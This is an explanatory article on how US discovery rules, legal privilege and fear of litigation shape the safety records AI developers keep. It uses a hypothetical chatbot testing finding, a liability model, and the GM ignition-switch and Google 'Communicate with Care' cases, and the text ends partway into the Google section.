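# How Legal Privilege and Fear of Litigation Shape AI Developers' Safety Records

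## Legal discovery, privilege and the safety records of AI developers

An AI developer's safety record is everything the company writes or stores about the risks of its systems, including test logs, chat messages, memos to executives and published reports. Employees write most of it for one another, but in the United States a court can order a company to give this material to people who are suing it, and regulators and auditors may read parts of it too. The main exception is legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers and certain papers it prepared for lawsuits. Both the possibility of disclosure and the protection of privilege can influence what employees write down.

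### One concern, four documents

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer is red teaming a chatbot (trying to make it behave harmfully) three weeks before its release. She notices that in very long conversations it stops warning users about a dangerous combination of two common medicines. She writes to a colleague on the company's chat system, "It forgets the warning after a hundred messages or so. Somebody is going to get hurt." The colleague runs 500 long test conversations and writes a test report showing that the warning was missing in 31 of them. At the launch meeting, where someone takes minutes, managers weigh a five-week fix against the release date, ask a company lawyer about liability, and decide to release on time with a partial fix. A month later, the company publishes a safety report on the model, with a note that reliability on medical topics "may vary in extended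 conversations."

Anyone can read the published report, but not its drafts. A user who took the two medicines and fell ill could sue and demand the chat message, the test report and the minutes to prove that the company knew. A shareholder who thinks the published report misled investors would want the same papers and the drafts, to compare with what the company told the public. So would a state attorney general suing under a consumer-protection law. Prosecutors can subpoena documents for a grand jury, and some agencies can demand them without a lawsuit. An auditor usually needs a contract or statute to get access, and may see the test report but not the chat.

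### What discovery reaches

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In federal courts, Title V of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs discovery. It provides for document requests, written questions called interrogatories, and depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness in person. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

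Rule 26 gives discovery a wide scope. A party may obtain any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The access factor favors the injured user, since she has no other way to see the company's tests. A document can be discoverable without being admissible at trial, so the company cannot withhold the engineer's message just because its tone is offhand.

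### The elements of attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects a communication from discovery no matter how much the other side needs it. Courts still use a definition by the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, which the D.C. Superior Court set out in eight parts in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a dispute over Meta's internal research. The privilege covers a communication that a client makes in confidence to seek legal advice from a lawyer who is acting as a lawyer. Neither the client nor the lawyer has to disclose it unless the client gives up the privilege. The party that claims the privilege must prove that it applies.

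Employees often think they can create privilege by labeling a message "privileged" or copying in a lawyer. The law firm McGuireWoods points to two rulings from April 2024 in which courts rejected the ideas that a label or a lawyer's mere presence is enough to protect a document. The engineer's chat message has no protection because she wasn't asking anyone for legal advice. The test report has none either, because a colleague wrote it so that managers could decide about the release.

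Suppose instead that the company lawyer had questioned the engineer. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court settled for federal courts whether answers like hers count as the client's words. Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, was making payments to foreign officials. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and some 33 other people. The tax authorities demanded the questionnaire answers and the interview notes. A federal appeals court held that the privilege covered only a "control group," the senior people who would act on the legal advice.

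The Supreme Court disagreed. Junior employees can create legal problems for a company, and they often hold the facts its lawyers need, so a privilege that excluded them would defeat its own purpose. The justices gave weight to the fact that Upjohn's employees had spoken to lawyers on their superiors' instructions, about their own duties, knowing that the company wanted legal advice, and that the company had kept their answers confidential. But the Court declined to turn these features into a general test, and Chief Justice Burger wrote separately to say that it should have. State courts were free to adopt a different rule, and an employee who answers a lawyer's questions cannot know which court will later decide whether her answers are privileged. *Sanctifying Secrecy* (Thornburg, 1993) cited decisions from Texas, Alaska and Illinois that still used the control-group test.

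Experts raise a similar difficulty, and AI testing involves many of them. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Louis Kovel, an accountant at a tax law firm, refused to tell a grand jury what one of the firm's clients had told him, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The appeals court threw out the sentence and sent the case back for more facts. It reasoned that an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's affairs should be treated like an interpreter who helps a lawyer understand a client's language. But putting accountants or scientists on a law firm's payroll does not extend privilege to them when they are "operating under their own steam." *Kovel Letter Attorney Client Privilege Risk in IRS Voluntary Disclosure*, by the tax lawyers Golding & Golding, quotes the court's rule that no privilege exists if "the advice sought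 is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's."

Courts have applied *Kovel* unevenly. The First Circuit refused to protect documents sent to or from the accounting firm Ernst & Young, even assuming *Kovel* applied. Beardslee, in *The Corporate Attorney-Client Privilege*, found little agreement among federal courts on the standard for outside consultants. When lawyers direct red teaming at an AI developer, the *Kovel* question is whether the testers are explaining the system to a lawyer who needs to advise on it, or running tests the developer wanted anyway.

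### Mixed legal and business advice

The launch minutes are the hardest of the four documents to classify for privilege, because the managers discussed engineering, the schedule and liability in the same meeting. Courts ask whether legal advice was the "primary purpose" of a communication, and they disagree about what that phrase means.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave companies the most generous reading of the privilege in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014). Harry Barko, who had worked for the defense contractor KBR, accused it of defrauding the government on contracts in Iraq and asked for the files of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over. He held that the privilege applied only if the communications would not have occurred "but for" the need for legal advice, and defense regulations would have required KBR to investigate anyway.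 The appeals court rejected that test. It wrote that legal advice need only be "one of the significant purposes" of a communication, because trying to find the single purpose of a communication that plainly has two can be "an inherently impossible task." Under this test, the privilege can cover an investigation that a regulation requires, including interviews that non-lawyers conduct at the direction of lawyers.

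Many other courts have asked which purpose predominates, which Thornburg calls "hardly a bright-line test." The Supreme Court took up *In re Grand Jury* to resolve the disagreement, then dismissed it in January 2023 without a decision. Kim (2024), in *Ethical lawyering, attorney-client privilege, and dual–purpose communications*, describes such mixed communications as being in a "no-man's land." In the invented case, the company would probably black out the lawyer's answer about liability and hand over the rest of the minutes, because the argument about five weeks against the release date was a business discussion, even with a lawyer present.

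### Work-product protection

Work-product protection, which has different elements from privilege, covers documents and other tangible things that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation or for trial. The representative may be a consultant or an insurer and need not be a lawyer. The Supreme Court created the protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), and it is now part of Rule 26(b)(3).

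The protection is also weaker. An opponent can get the material by showing that it has a substantial need for it and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must shield the lawyers' opinions and theories, and in *Upjohn* the Supreme Court said a "far stronger showing" would be needed to force disclosure of a lawyer's notes of what witnesses had said.

The test report does not meet the second element, because the colleague would have written it even if no one expected a lawsuit. If the injured user threatened to sue and the company's lawyers ordered a second round of tests to prepare a defense, those results would probably qualify. But if the company had since withdrawn that version of the chatbot, the user could not run the tests herself and would have a fair argument for substantial need.

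Recent case law favors companies whose lawyers are in charge from the start. In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled on two internal investigations at FirstEnergy, a utility whose shareholders had sued it for securities fraud after a bribery scheme. According to Wachtell Lipton (2025), the protections hold when counsel directs the investigation for a clear legal purpose, even if the findings also inform business decisions. A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit reaffirms core protections for outside counsel investigations in FirstEnergy win* adds that they cover work undertaken "because of" significant legal risk, and that FirstEnergy did not lose them by sharing results with its independent auditors.

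### Facts stay open to discovery

Privilege covers communications but not the facts in them. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court, quoting an earlier decision, explained that a client need not reveal what he told his lawyer, but may not refuse to disclose a relevant fact merely because he also told it to his lawyer. The tax authorities could not obtain the questionnaires, but they were free to question the employees and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

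Thornburg illustrates the rule with an employee who tests widgets. The employee writes to the company's lawyer that the design is defective, that widgets sometimes explode, and that his supervisor told him to mind his own business. The memo is probably privileged, but if an injured customer's lawyer later asks him under oath whether he knew of problems with the widgets, he has to answer. Similarly, if the AI engineer had sent her concern only to the company's lawyer, she would still have to testify about the missing warnings, and the test logs would still be discoverable.

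Litigants sometimes err in the other direction by reading the rule too broadly. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) discusses a former deputy sheriff who cited the line about facts to demand a lawyer's investigation notes. The line entitled her to ask witnesses what had happened, but not to read what the lawyer wrote about it.

In practice the difference can matter a great deal. Thornburg concedes that privilege makes the underlying information harder and more expensive to find, since the opponent has to ask the right person the right question. Test results are harder to recover this way than most facts, because two years later a witness may remember that warnings went missing but not that it happened in 31 of 500 conversations.

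### How courts check a claim of privilege

A company that withholds a document as privileged must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim without learning the contents. Companies usually do this with a privilege log, which lists the withheld documents and the grounds for withholding each. Redgrave, Zolner and Leibell (2026) note that the federal rules do not strictly require logs, although nearly everyone uses them, and that disputes over them used to come late in discovery. Amendments ordered by the U.S. Supreme Court (2025), in force since December 1, 2025, require the parties to discuss at the outset how they will present their privilege claims (Arnold & Porter, *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here*, 2025).

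If the other side still objects, the judge can read the documents privately, a step called *in camera* review. A company that hands over a privileged document by mistake can demand it back, which is called clawback. The recipient must then stop using the document until the court rules, and the company still has to prove that it was privileged.

Waiver is the loss of privilege, usually because the client discloses the advice or relies on it in the case. The D.C. Superior Court distinguished revealing a specific communication with a lawyer, which waives privilege, from talking publicly about the same topic, which does not. A party that reveals part of a privileged exchange to gain an advantage in litigation may have to reveal the rest. If the chatbot's developer defended the launch by testifying that its lawyers had approved it, the developer would probably have to hand over what the lawyers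 wrote.

The crime-fraud exception removes privilege from advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. The party challenging the privilege needs to show probable cause, which is well short of proof that any crime took place. Some courts, including those in the District of Columbia, extend the exception to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system."

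### Whether privilege makes people franker

The usual defense of privilege is that people tell lawyers the truth only if nobody can use it against them, and that lawyers who know the truth can help clients obey the law. In *Upjohn*, the government argued that fear of liability already leads companies to consult lawyers. The Court answered, without offering data, that investigations would be shallower without privilege.

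The little data available comes from surveys of clients and lawyers in general, conducted long before anyone sued an AI developer. Thornburg, who wants to abolish the corporate privilege, reviews four of them. In a 1962 study in the *Yale Law Journal*, lawyers were much more convinced than laypeople that privilege encourages disclosure, and most laypeople said they would still use lawyers if there were less secrecy. In a 1980s survey by Fred Zacharias, 11.3% of clients admitted withholding information from their lawyers even with the privilege in place. Law students at the University of Iowa found that 69.3% of corporate lawyers had at some time raised confidentiality when interviewing employees, while employees showed concern about it only 28.8% of the time.

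Vincent Alexander's 1989 study is the most detailed, with 182 interviews of corporate lawyers, executives and federal judges in New York. About two-thirds of the lawyers had invoked privilege to encourage candor at least once in five years, but 70% also indicated that they often aimed solely to keep material out of discovery. Of the executives, 69.2% would have sought legal advice just as often under a weaker, qualified privilege. Awareness of the privilege is also lower among less senior employees, which matters here because the people who find faults in AI systems are rarely executives. In a 2005 survey of lawyers published by NACDL, the US association of criminal defense lawyers, 88.5% believed that senior employees of their corporate clients knew of the privilege or relied on it, while 61.8% believed this of middle- and lower-level employees.

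None of this evidence measures candor directly. The surveys asked people with a stake in the privilege for their opinion of it, and researchers who tried to observe real conversations failed because the lawyers would not risk a waiver. The results are compatible with a modest gain in frankness, but they give little support to the stronger claim that employees would keep quiet without the privilege. Thornburg's better argument may be that privilege can encourage an employee to speak frankly only if she can tell, when she speaks, that it will hold, and the mixed-purpose and *Kovel* cases make that hard even for lawyers.

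### Four ways a record can mislead

A stranger who reads the chatbot company's files years later could be misled because somebody withheld a document, reworded it, deleted it or never wrote it. The lawyer's part of the launch minutes may be blacked out. The wording of the test report may have changed from "no warning in 31 of 500 conversations" to "warning consistency varies with length." An automatic setting may have deleted the chat message, which can be unlawful if the company already had a duty to preserve it. Or the engineer may have spoken to her colleague in person and left no written record.

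Privilege directly causes only the withholding of documents, not the softening or omission of warnings. A withheld document still exists and should appear on a log, a judge can read it, and waiver or the crime-fraud exception can lead to its disclosure. Those procedures are of little use when a sentence has been softened and the earlier draft is gone, and of no use when nobody wrote the warning down. Lawyers' advice can still encourage all three practices, and privilege may then hide that advice. Research on cybersecurity offers an analogy, though not evidence about AI. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods) draws on more than sixty interviews to describe how lawyers limit and shape what firms write after a breach, which keeps damaging information from outsiders even when the privilege claim fails.

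A record is sanitized when people leave out, delete or soften risk information because of how outsiders might use it. This also harms people inside the company. The engineer who takes over the chatbot next year can still ask the legal department for a withheld memo, but not for a message that her predecessor decided not to send.

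## Why a written warning can cost a company more than an unwritten one

If the user who took the two medicines sues the chatbot's developer for negligence, she has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. That depends partly on foreseeability, meaning whether a sensible company would have seen the danger coming. The engineer's chat message nearly proves that the danger was foreseeable, because it is a dated prediction that somebody will get hurt.

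Her lawyer could argue foreseeability without the message, because US product law generally holds sellers responsible for dangers they should have known about as well as those they knew about. But proving what a developer should have known takes expert witnesses, and the company will bring its own to testify that nobody in the industry was testing such long conversations at the time. With the message in evidence, the lawyer can skip most of that argument.

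### Knowledge and punitive damages

What a company knew also matters when a jury sets damages. Compensatory damages cover the injured person's losses. Punitive damages are added as punishment and usually require proof of something worse than carelessness. California, for example, allows them for malice, which includes a willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A plaintiff will struggle to prove conscious disregard unless she can show that someone at the company knew of the danger.

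Most of the evidence on how juries treat such proof comes from the car industry, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. The best-known case is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). A Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and severely burning 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. According to the court's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages. When Ford asked for a new trial, Grimshaw had to give up all but $3.5 million of the punitive award. His total award was therefore about 51 times his compensatory damages under the jury's verdict, and about 2.4 times after the reduction.

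Juries may react even more strongly to a document that weighs safety against cost. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) describes the death of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old thrown from a Chrysler minivan when its rear door opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered and rejected a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later reversed. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child, when they should compare the cost of changing every vehicle with the number of deaths the change would prevent.

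Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car accident case. In some versions, the company had analyzed the risks and costs before deciding against a safety improvement. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done this analysis, even if the analysis was sound. They also set higher damages when the company had put a higher dollar value on a human life, as government agencies do, apparently because they used that figure as a starting point.

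These participants answered a survey and did not sit through a trial. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) reports a later experiment in which the size of awards depended on how lawyers presented the analysis. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, and other scholars have criticized the case for reform that Viscusi and his co-authors based on such research. The experiment also tested written trade-offs, not simple warnings, so in the chatbot example its results apply more to the launch minutes, in which managers weighed a five-week fix against the release date, than to the engineer's message.

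### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A product has a probability p of causing a harm that would bring damages of D. If nobody wrote a warning, the chance that a court holds the company liable is q0. With a written warning, that chance rises to q1, and punitive awards multiply the damages by m. The company's expected cost is p × q0 × D without a written warning and p × q1 × m × D with one.

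Suppose p is 1%, D is $1 billion, q0 is 0.3, q1 is 0.6 and m is 2. The expected cost is $3 million without a written warning and $12 million with one. But if the written warning leads to a fix that cuts p to 0.2%, the expected cost falls to $2.4 million, less than the $3 million expected without a warning in writing. A written warning lowers the expected cost when the fix cuts p to less than q0/(q1 × m) of its original value, which is a quarter in this example.

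This calculation leaves out the price of the fix. Writing the warning and fixing the fault saves the company only $0.6 million compared with silence, so silence is cheaper if the fix costs $1 million. The public would still benefit from that fix, which reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $2 million. The calculation also assumes that the company would not have fixed the fault after a spoken warning. Fixing it without a written warning would have been cheapest, with an expected liability of $0.6 million.

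If the company is not going to fix the fault, writing the warning down adds $9 million to its expected cost and brings no benefit. This added cost is proportional to both the probability and the size of the harm. For an equally likely fault that would cause $100,000 of damage, it is $900, and no executive would care what employees wrote about it. The company saves the most by leaving a warning unwritten when the risk is serious and managers have decided to accept it.

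### When damages exceed what the company can pay

The penalty has a limit, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident. A $100,000 judgment is no worse for that person than a $30,000 one, so the larger threat adds no incentive to be careful. He applies the same reasoning to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

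If the company in the model can pay at most $2 billion, the costs change as follows:

| Damages (D) | Expected cost, unwritten | Expected cost, written | Extra cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.3 million | $1.2 million | $0.9 million |
| $1 billion | $3 million | $12 million | $9 million |
| $2 billion | $6 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| $20 billion | $6 million | $12 million | $6 million |

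The extra cost of a written warning peaks at damages of $1 billion, where the doubled award takes everything the company has. Above that, punitive damages add less and less, and from $2 billion they add nothing. The warning still makes liability more likely, so the motive for silence levels off but doesn't disappear. A fix also now needs to cut p by only half for writing the warning to save the company money.

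For a catastrophe, then, the company's financial motives to keep quiet and to prevent the harm are both small compared with the harm itself. In the last row of the table, the expected harm to the public is $200 million, and the company bears at most $12 million of it. The model leaves out other reasons an executive might fear a damaging document, such as bad publicity or prosecution.

### The 6D effect

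The forum post *The 6D effect* (short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers") observes that companies avoid discussing risks in email because, without documents, plaintiffs have trouble proving what a company knew. It argues that a single email about a risk can therefore make a company more careful, especially if an employee sent it, because managers know it could come out in discovery. The post advises employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and it urges companies working on advanced AI to document all their discussions of risk.

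The model supports part of this argument. In the worked case, fixing the fault saves the company $2.4 million if nobody has written a warning and $9.6 million if somebody has. Once the engineer has sent her message, the company should be willing to pay four times as much for a fix. The company would pay for a $5 million fix only if she had sent the message, and that fix would prevent $8 million of expected harm.

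But the company would still have been better off if she had never written the warning. It would pay $5 million for the fix and face another $2.4 million in expected liability, compared with $3 million for doing nothing about an unwritten warning. The 6D effect is strongest for a warning that already exists, but it also gives executives who understand these costs a reason to discourage future written warnings.

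The post's evidence does not resolve this problem. Its examples include the Pinto case and the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. In both, as the post describes them, companies ignored warnings. These cases help show that documents can increase liability, but not that they make companies careful. But cases where a warning worked would be hard to find, since a fault fixed in time rarely leads to a lawsuit.

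Some evidence suggests that companies react by analyzing less. General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, and *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) attributes the company's lack of systematic thinking about safety to the hostile way courts had treated corporate risk analyses. In one such case, in 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against GM, partly because the company had compared the risk of burn injuries with the cost of design changes. This is one scholar's explanation of one company's behavior, but unlike the post's examples, it describes a response over many years.

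One reader who replied to the post objected that a plaintiff's lawyer can make an innocent message look damning. The company might spend millions of dollars proving that it did nothing wrong, so it settles for $250,000 instead. This reader had once suggested that their employer copy a database in breach of the owner's terms of service. The legal department did not dispute the reasoning, but asked the reader to keep such ideas out of discoverable channels because proving the reasoning right in court would cost money.

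The objection is strong for idle speculation. If employees sent 1,000 speculative messages a year and one in 500 led to a settlement of that size, the company would pay $500,000 a year, mostly for unfounded worries. The objection is much weaker for a finding such as 31 missing warnings in 500 test conversations. Another reader described a company lawyer who joined an email thread full of guesses and asked anyone with direct knowledge of a problem to report it through the official route. That distinction seems reasonable, but it would exclude some useful guesses. The engineer in the chatbot example was partly guessing when she wrote her message, and her colleague ran the tests because he read it.

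A railway engineer made a different objection, that fear of documents can lead to too much caution. After someone pointed out in an email that operators could sound a train's horn in a way that broke the rules, the company made the horns on new trains louder. The engineer thought this saved no lives and annoyed everyone who lived near the tracks. The model also allows for too much caution, since a company with a written warning would pay up to $9.6 million for a fix that prevents only $8 million of harm.

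The longest exchange was about whether the document matters at all, since the engineer could testify that she had warned her manager. One reader thought a company would rarely deny such a conversation. If the company pointed to the lack of a written record, the other side could show the jury its rules against creating one. Others replied that managers would say they did not recall the conversation, and that whistleblowers keep copies of documents for good reason. Testimony probably narrows the gap between q0 and q1 when the witness is willing and her memory is clear. But the plaintiff has to find her first, and by then she may have forgotten the numbers.

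### Choosing not to know

A company can also avoid a written warning by never running the test that would produce one. Scholars of law and economics disagree about whether liability encourages this. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied a company that can find out how dangerous its activity is before deciding how careful to be. He found that strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, gives it the right incentive to investigate, because it bears the full cost of choosing the wrong precautions. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts count a failure to investigate as carelessness.

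Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, objects that this result assumes injured people can get their evidence elsewhere. She writes about chemicals that may cause cancer or other illness decades after exposure. A plaintiff must produce scientific research showing that the product can cause her illness, and usually only the manufacturer can do that research. Government programs cannot test enough substances to replace it. By 1987 they had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated. A manufacturer that does no tests therefore gets what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance," while one that tests and finds a danger has produced the evidence that plaintiffs need to sue it.

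Good testing does not reliably protect the manufacturer either. Some courts excuse a company that did "state-of-the-art" research and still missed a danger, but others do not, and the plaintiff usually chooses where to sue. If a judge or jury finds that the research fell even slightly short of the standard, the company loses the defense, and the plaintiff can use any bad results against it.

Wagner reported that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. This gap fits her theory but does not prove it, since testing is expensive and she blames liability law for only part of the shortfall. She also limits the argument to harms that appear slowly and could have many causes. Chatbot users are in a better position than the plaintiffs she describes, because they have transcripts of their conversations and outside researchers can test a chatbot for as long as it stays on the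 market. The argument would apply more closely to the effects of several years of chatbot use on mental health, where the developer may be the only one with enough data to detect a pattern.

Insurance can give a company a reason to stay ignorant of a risk even when information is free. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) models a company that does not know whether its activity is safe or dangerous. If it stays ignorant, it can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it can choose its precautions better, but it may learn that the activity is dangerous and have to pay a higher premium. A risk-averse company may prefer the certainty of the average price. Without insurance, liability gives the same company a reason to investigate.

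Choosing not to look for a problem damages a safety record more than choosing not to write it down. If the engineer tells her colleague about the missing warnings in person, a lawyer can still question both of them under oath, but they will have nothing to disclose if nobody has tested the model in long conversations.

### Reasons to write the warning down

A company that intends to fix a fault has good reason to keep a record of it. Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, even for an accident it foresaw. Shavell shows that this exemption gives companies a sharper incentive to take care than strict liability does. But to avoid liability, a company may have to persuade a court that it was careful, and the most convincing evidence is a dated warning followed by test results and a repair.

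Suppose that in the model such a record lowers the chance of liability to 0.1 and rules out punitive damages. The expected cost is then $0.2 million with a documented fix, compared with $0.6 million with an undocumented one. Viscusi's experiment does not contradict this, because the companies in his scenarios had decided against the safety improvement. A record of careful reasoning may also help more when a judge decides the case. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than ordinary citizens.

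Some statutes penalize companies that fail to record or report certain dangers, but a duty to report what a company knows does not require it to investigate. Wagner notes that only about 17% of the notices manufacturers had to file before selling new chemicals contained any information about long-term safety.

The most practical reason to write is that colleagues need to know what others have found. A spoken warning reaches only the people in the room, and they may soon forget the details. The engineer's message led to 500 test conversations, and the report on them gave managers a failure rate to consider at the launch meeting. If neither document had been written, the company might have released the chatbot without even the partial fix.

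The engineer has her own reason to put a warning in writing. One reader of *The 6D effect* pointed out that companies often try to blame junior employees after a catastrophe, and that a written warning protects the person who sent it. She needs that protection most if the danger is serious and her managers decide not to fix it, which is also when the message could cost the company the most.

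## Company rules on how employees write about risk

A company can reduce the legal risk of written warnings without banning them by teaching employees to word them differently. The advice may come from training slides, a lawyer who joins an email thread, or older colleagues who have picked up the habit. The best-documented examples come from a carmaker and an antitrust case about Google's search business, so they apply to AI safety work only by analogy.

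### One test finding in three versions

Suppose the engineer's colleague first reports the results of his 500 test conversations like this:

> In 31 of 500 long conversations, the chatbot failed to warn about a dangerous combination of two common medicines. Every failure came after the hundredth message. This is a safety defect that could kill someone, and we should not release the model until we have fixed it.

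His manager, who has taken a course on careful writing, changes the report to:

> In 31 of 500 long conversations, the chatbot did not show the warning about combining the two medicines. All 31 cases came after the hundredth message.

The manager then emails the launch team and copies in a company lawyer:

> Privileged and confidential. Adding Legal for advice. Warning consistency varies with conversation length. Let's discuss on Thursday's call.

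Replacing words that imply fault loses little information here. "Did not show the warning" describes the same event as "failed to warn," and the numbers are unchanged.

Removing the conclusions removes more information. A later reader with medical training could work out that the combination might kill someone, but she could not learn that the tester had thought so or had advised against releasing the model. Those opinions would be the most damaging to the company in a negligence case, but they were also what the launch team most needed to know.

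The email also leaves out the observations. A reader cannot tell from it how often the warning was missing, after how many messages, or for which medicines, or even whether longer conversations produce fewer warnings or more. If the test logs survive, she could recount the missing warnings, but the email gives her little reason to look for the logs.

When employees move a discussion to a call, their objections and answers go unrecorded unless someone takes notes. Chat messages that are deleted automatically, as many of Google's were, have much the same effect.

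An email does not become privileged because an employee copies in a lawyer and labels it "privileged," but the label may persuade the people who review documents for a lawsuit to withhold it. The other side then has to spot the email on a privilege log and challenge the claim.

### The words General Motors told engineers to avoid

On January 31, 2008, General Motors (GM) held a training session for engineers who worked on car interiors. The slides are public because they are an exhibit to the *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

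One slide, headed "Judgment Words," lists 68 words and phrases that engineers were to keep out of reports and presentations, and also bans anything with a biblical connotation. Some of the words are lurid, such as "rolling sarcophagus," "Kevorkianesque" and "widow-maker," but others, including "dangerous," "defect," "failed," "problem," "safety" and "serious," are hard to avoid when describing a hazard. The blunt version of the chatbot finding uses five of the listed words in three sentences.

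The next slide offers substitutes:

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect, defective | Does not perform to design |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
| Failed | "Broke & separated 10mm" or "Visible crack 25mm long" |

The substitutes for "failed" would improve most reports, since a repair team can do more with the length of a crack than with the word "failed." The substitute for "defect" is worse than the original because a part can perform exactly as designed and still be defective if the design is bad.

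"Defect" is also a legal term. Under the federal Safety Act, a carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. GM's list of words to avoid includes both "defect" and "safety related," so an engineer who followed it could not describe a fault in the terms the law uses. The duty applies whatever words the engineer chooses, but a manager who reads that a switch "does not perform to design" has less reason to ask whether the company must report it.

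The slides told engineers to imagine how they would react if a newspaper or television station reported what they had written. One slide shows a headline about Ford dismissing a call to fix a latch. The next quotes a memo from March 2000 in which a Ford engineer recommended a campaign to fix vehicles with a certain type of handle. The quoted sentence contains none of the 69 entries and no speculation. If the memo was meant as a warning, better wording would not have helped Ford, because the recommendation itself was embarrassing.

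Engineers at the training learned to avoid the word "problem," even though an earlier slide gave "not recognizing buds of problems" as a recurring reason for recalls.

### Whether the rules delayed a recall

In February 2014, GM began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. The recall grew to about 2.19 million U.S. vehicles. GM said the switches had caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

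In the consent order that May, GM admitted failing to report the defect within five working days. It agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum for a related series of violations. The US Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty* called this the highest civil penalty from an NHTSA investigation of recall violations. GM also owed $7,000 a day for not fully answering NHTSA's questions on time.

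The $35 million was for late reporting, not for the slides. But the order also required GM's new training to "expressly disavow" statements like those in the writing guidelines, and this commitment continued after the order's three-year term. A GM spokesman told reporters that the company's culture had changed since 2008 and pointed to a new program to encourage employees to speak up about safety, according to Fox Business' *GM to engineers*.

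Nobody has shown that the writing rules delayed the recall. NHTSA's acting head said only that the training "could have compounded" failures in how GM made decisions (Friedman, 2014, *GM Consent Order Press Conference*). GM hired a former federal prosecutor, Anton Valukas, whose team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The list of causes he gave the Senate did not mention the rules (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*).

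His account starts with an engineer who approved a switch that did not meet GM's specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, and he later told investigators that he had never changed the switch. Other engineers knew about the stalling in 2004 and 2005, years before the 2008 training, but they treated it as an inconvenience because they did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags.

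GM was also slow to act when an employee described the danger plainly. Friedman quoted a September 2012 email in which a GM engineer explained that a driver's knee could turn the ignition off and that the airbags would then not deploy. GM took another 17 months to start the recall.

The best evidence that wording mattered predates the slides. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) describes a bulletin GM sent to dealers and NHTSA in December 2005 about the ignition fault. A draft said that the cars could "stall," but GM removed the word because it might attract the regulator's attention. MPR News also reports Valukas's finding that GM's failure to classify the fault as a safety issue directly reduced the urgency of the work. Softer language probably made it easier to keep classifying the fault as a non-safety issue, though the engineers' misunderstanding of the airbags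 would have supported that classification anyway.

Valukas's report also found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. No witness could name a lawyer who had said so, and the investigators found no written instruction. Many meetings left no clear record of who attended or what they decided. Without notes, it is harder to learn whether cautious language changed any decision.

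The report itself also warrants some caution, because GM commissioned it. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called it a "whitewash" in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) and complained that the investigators had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA on the recalled models. This criticism makes the report's list of causes less authoritative, but it does not show that the writing rules caused the delay.

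### Google's "Communicate with Care"

In March 2022 the US Justice Department, which was suing Google for monopolizing internet search, asked the judge to punish the company for misusing privilege. Its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion to Sanction Google* (2022) said Google had trained employees for almost a decade to disguise business emails as requests for legal advice. It called the practice "Communicate with Care," a phrase from Google's training.

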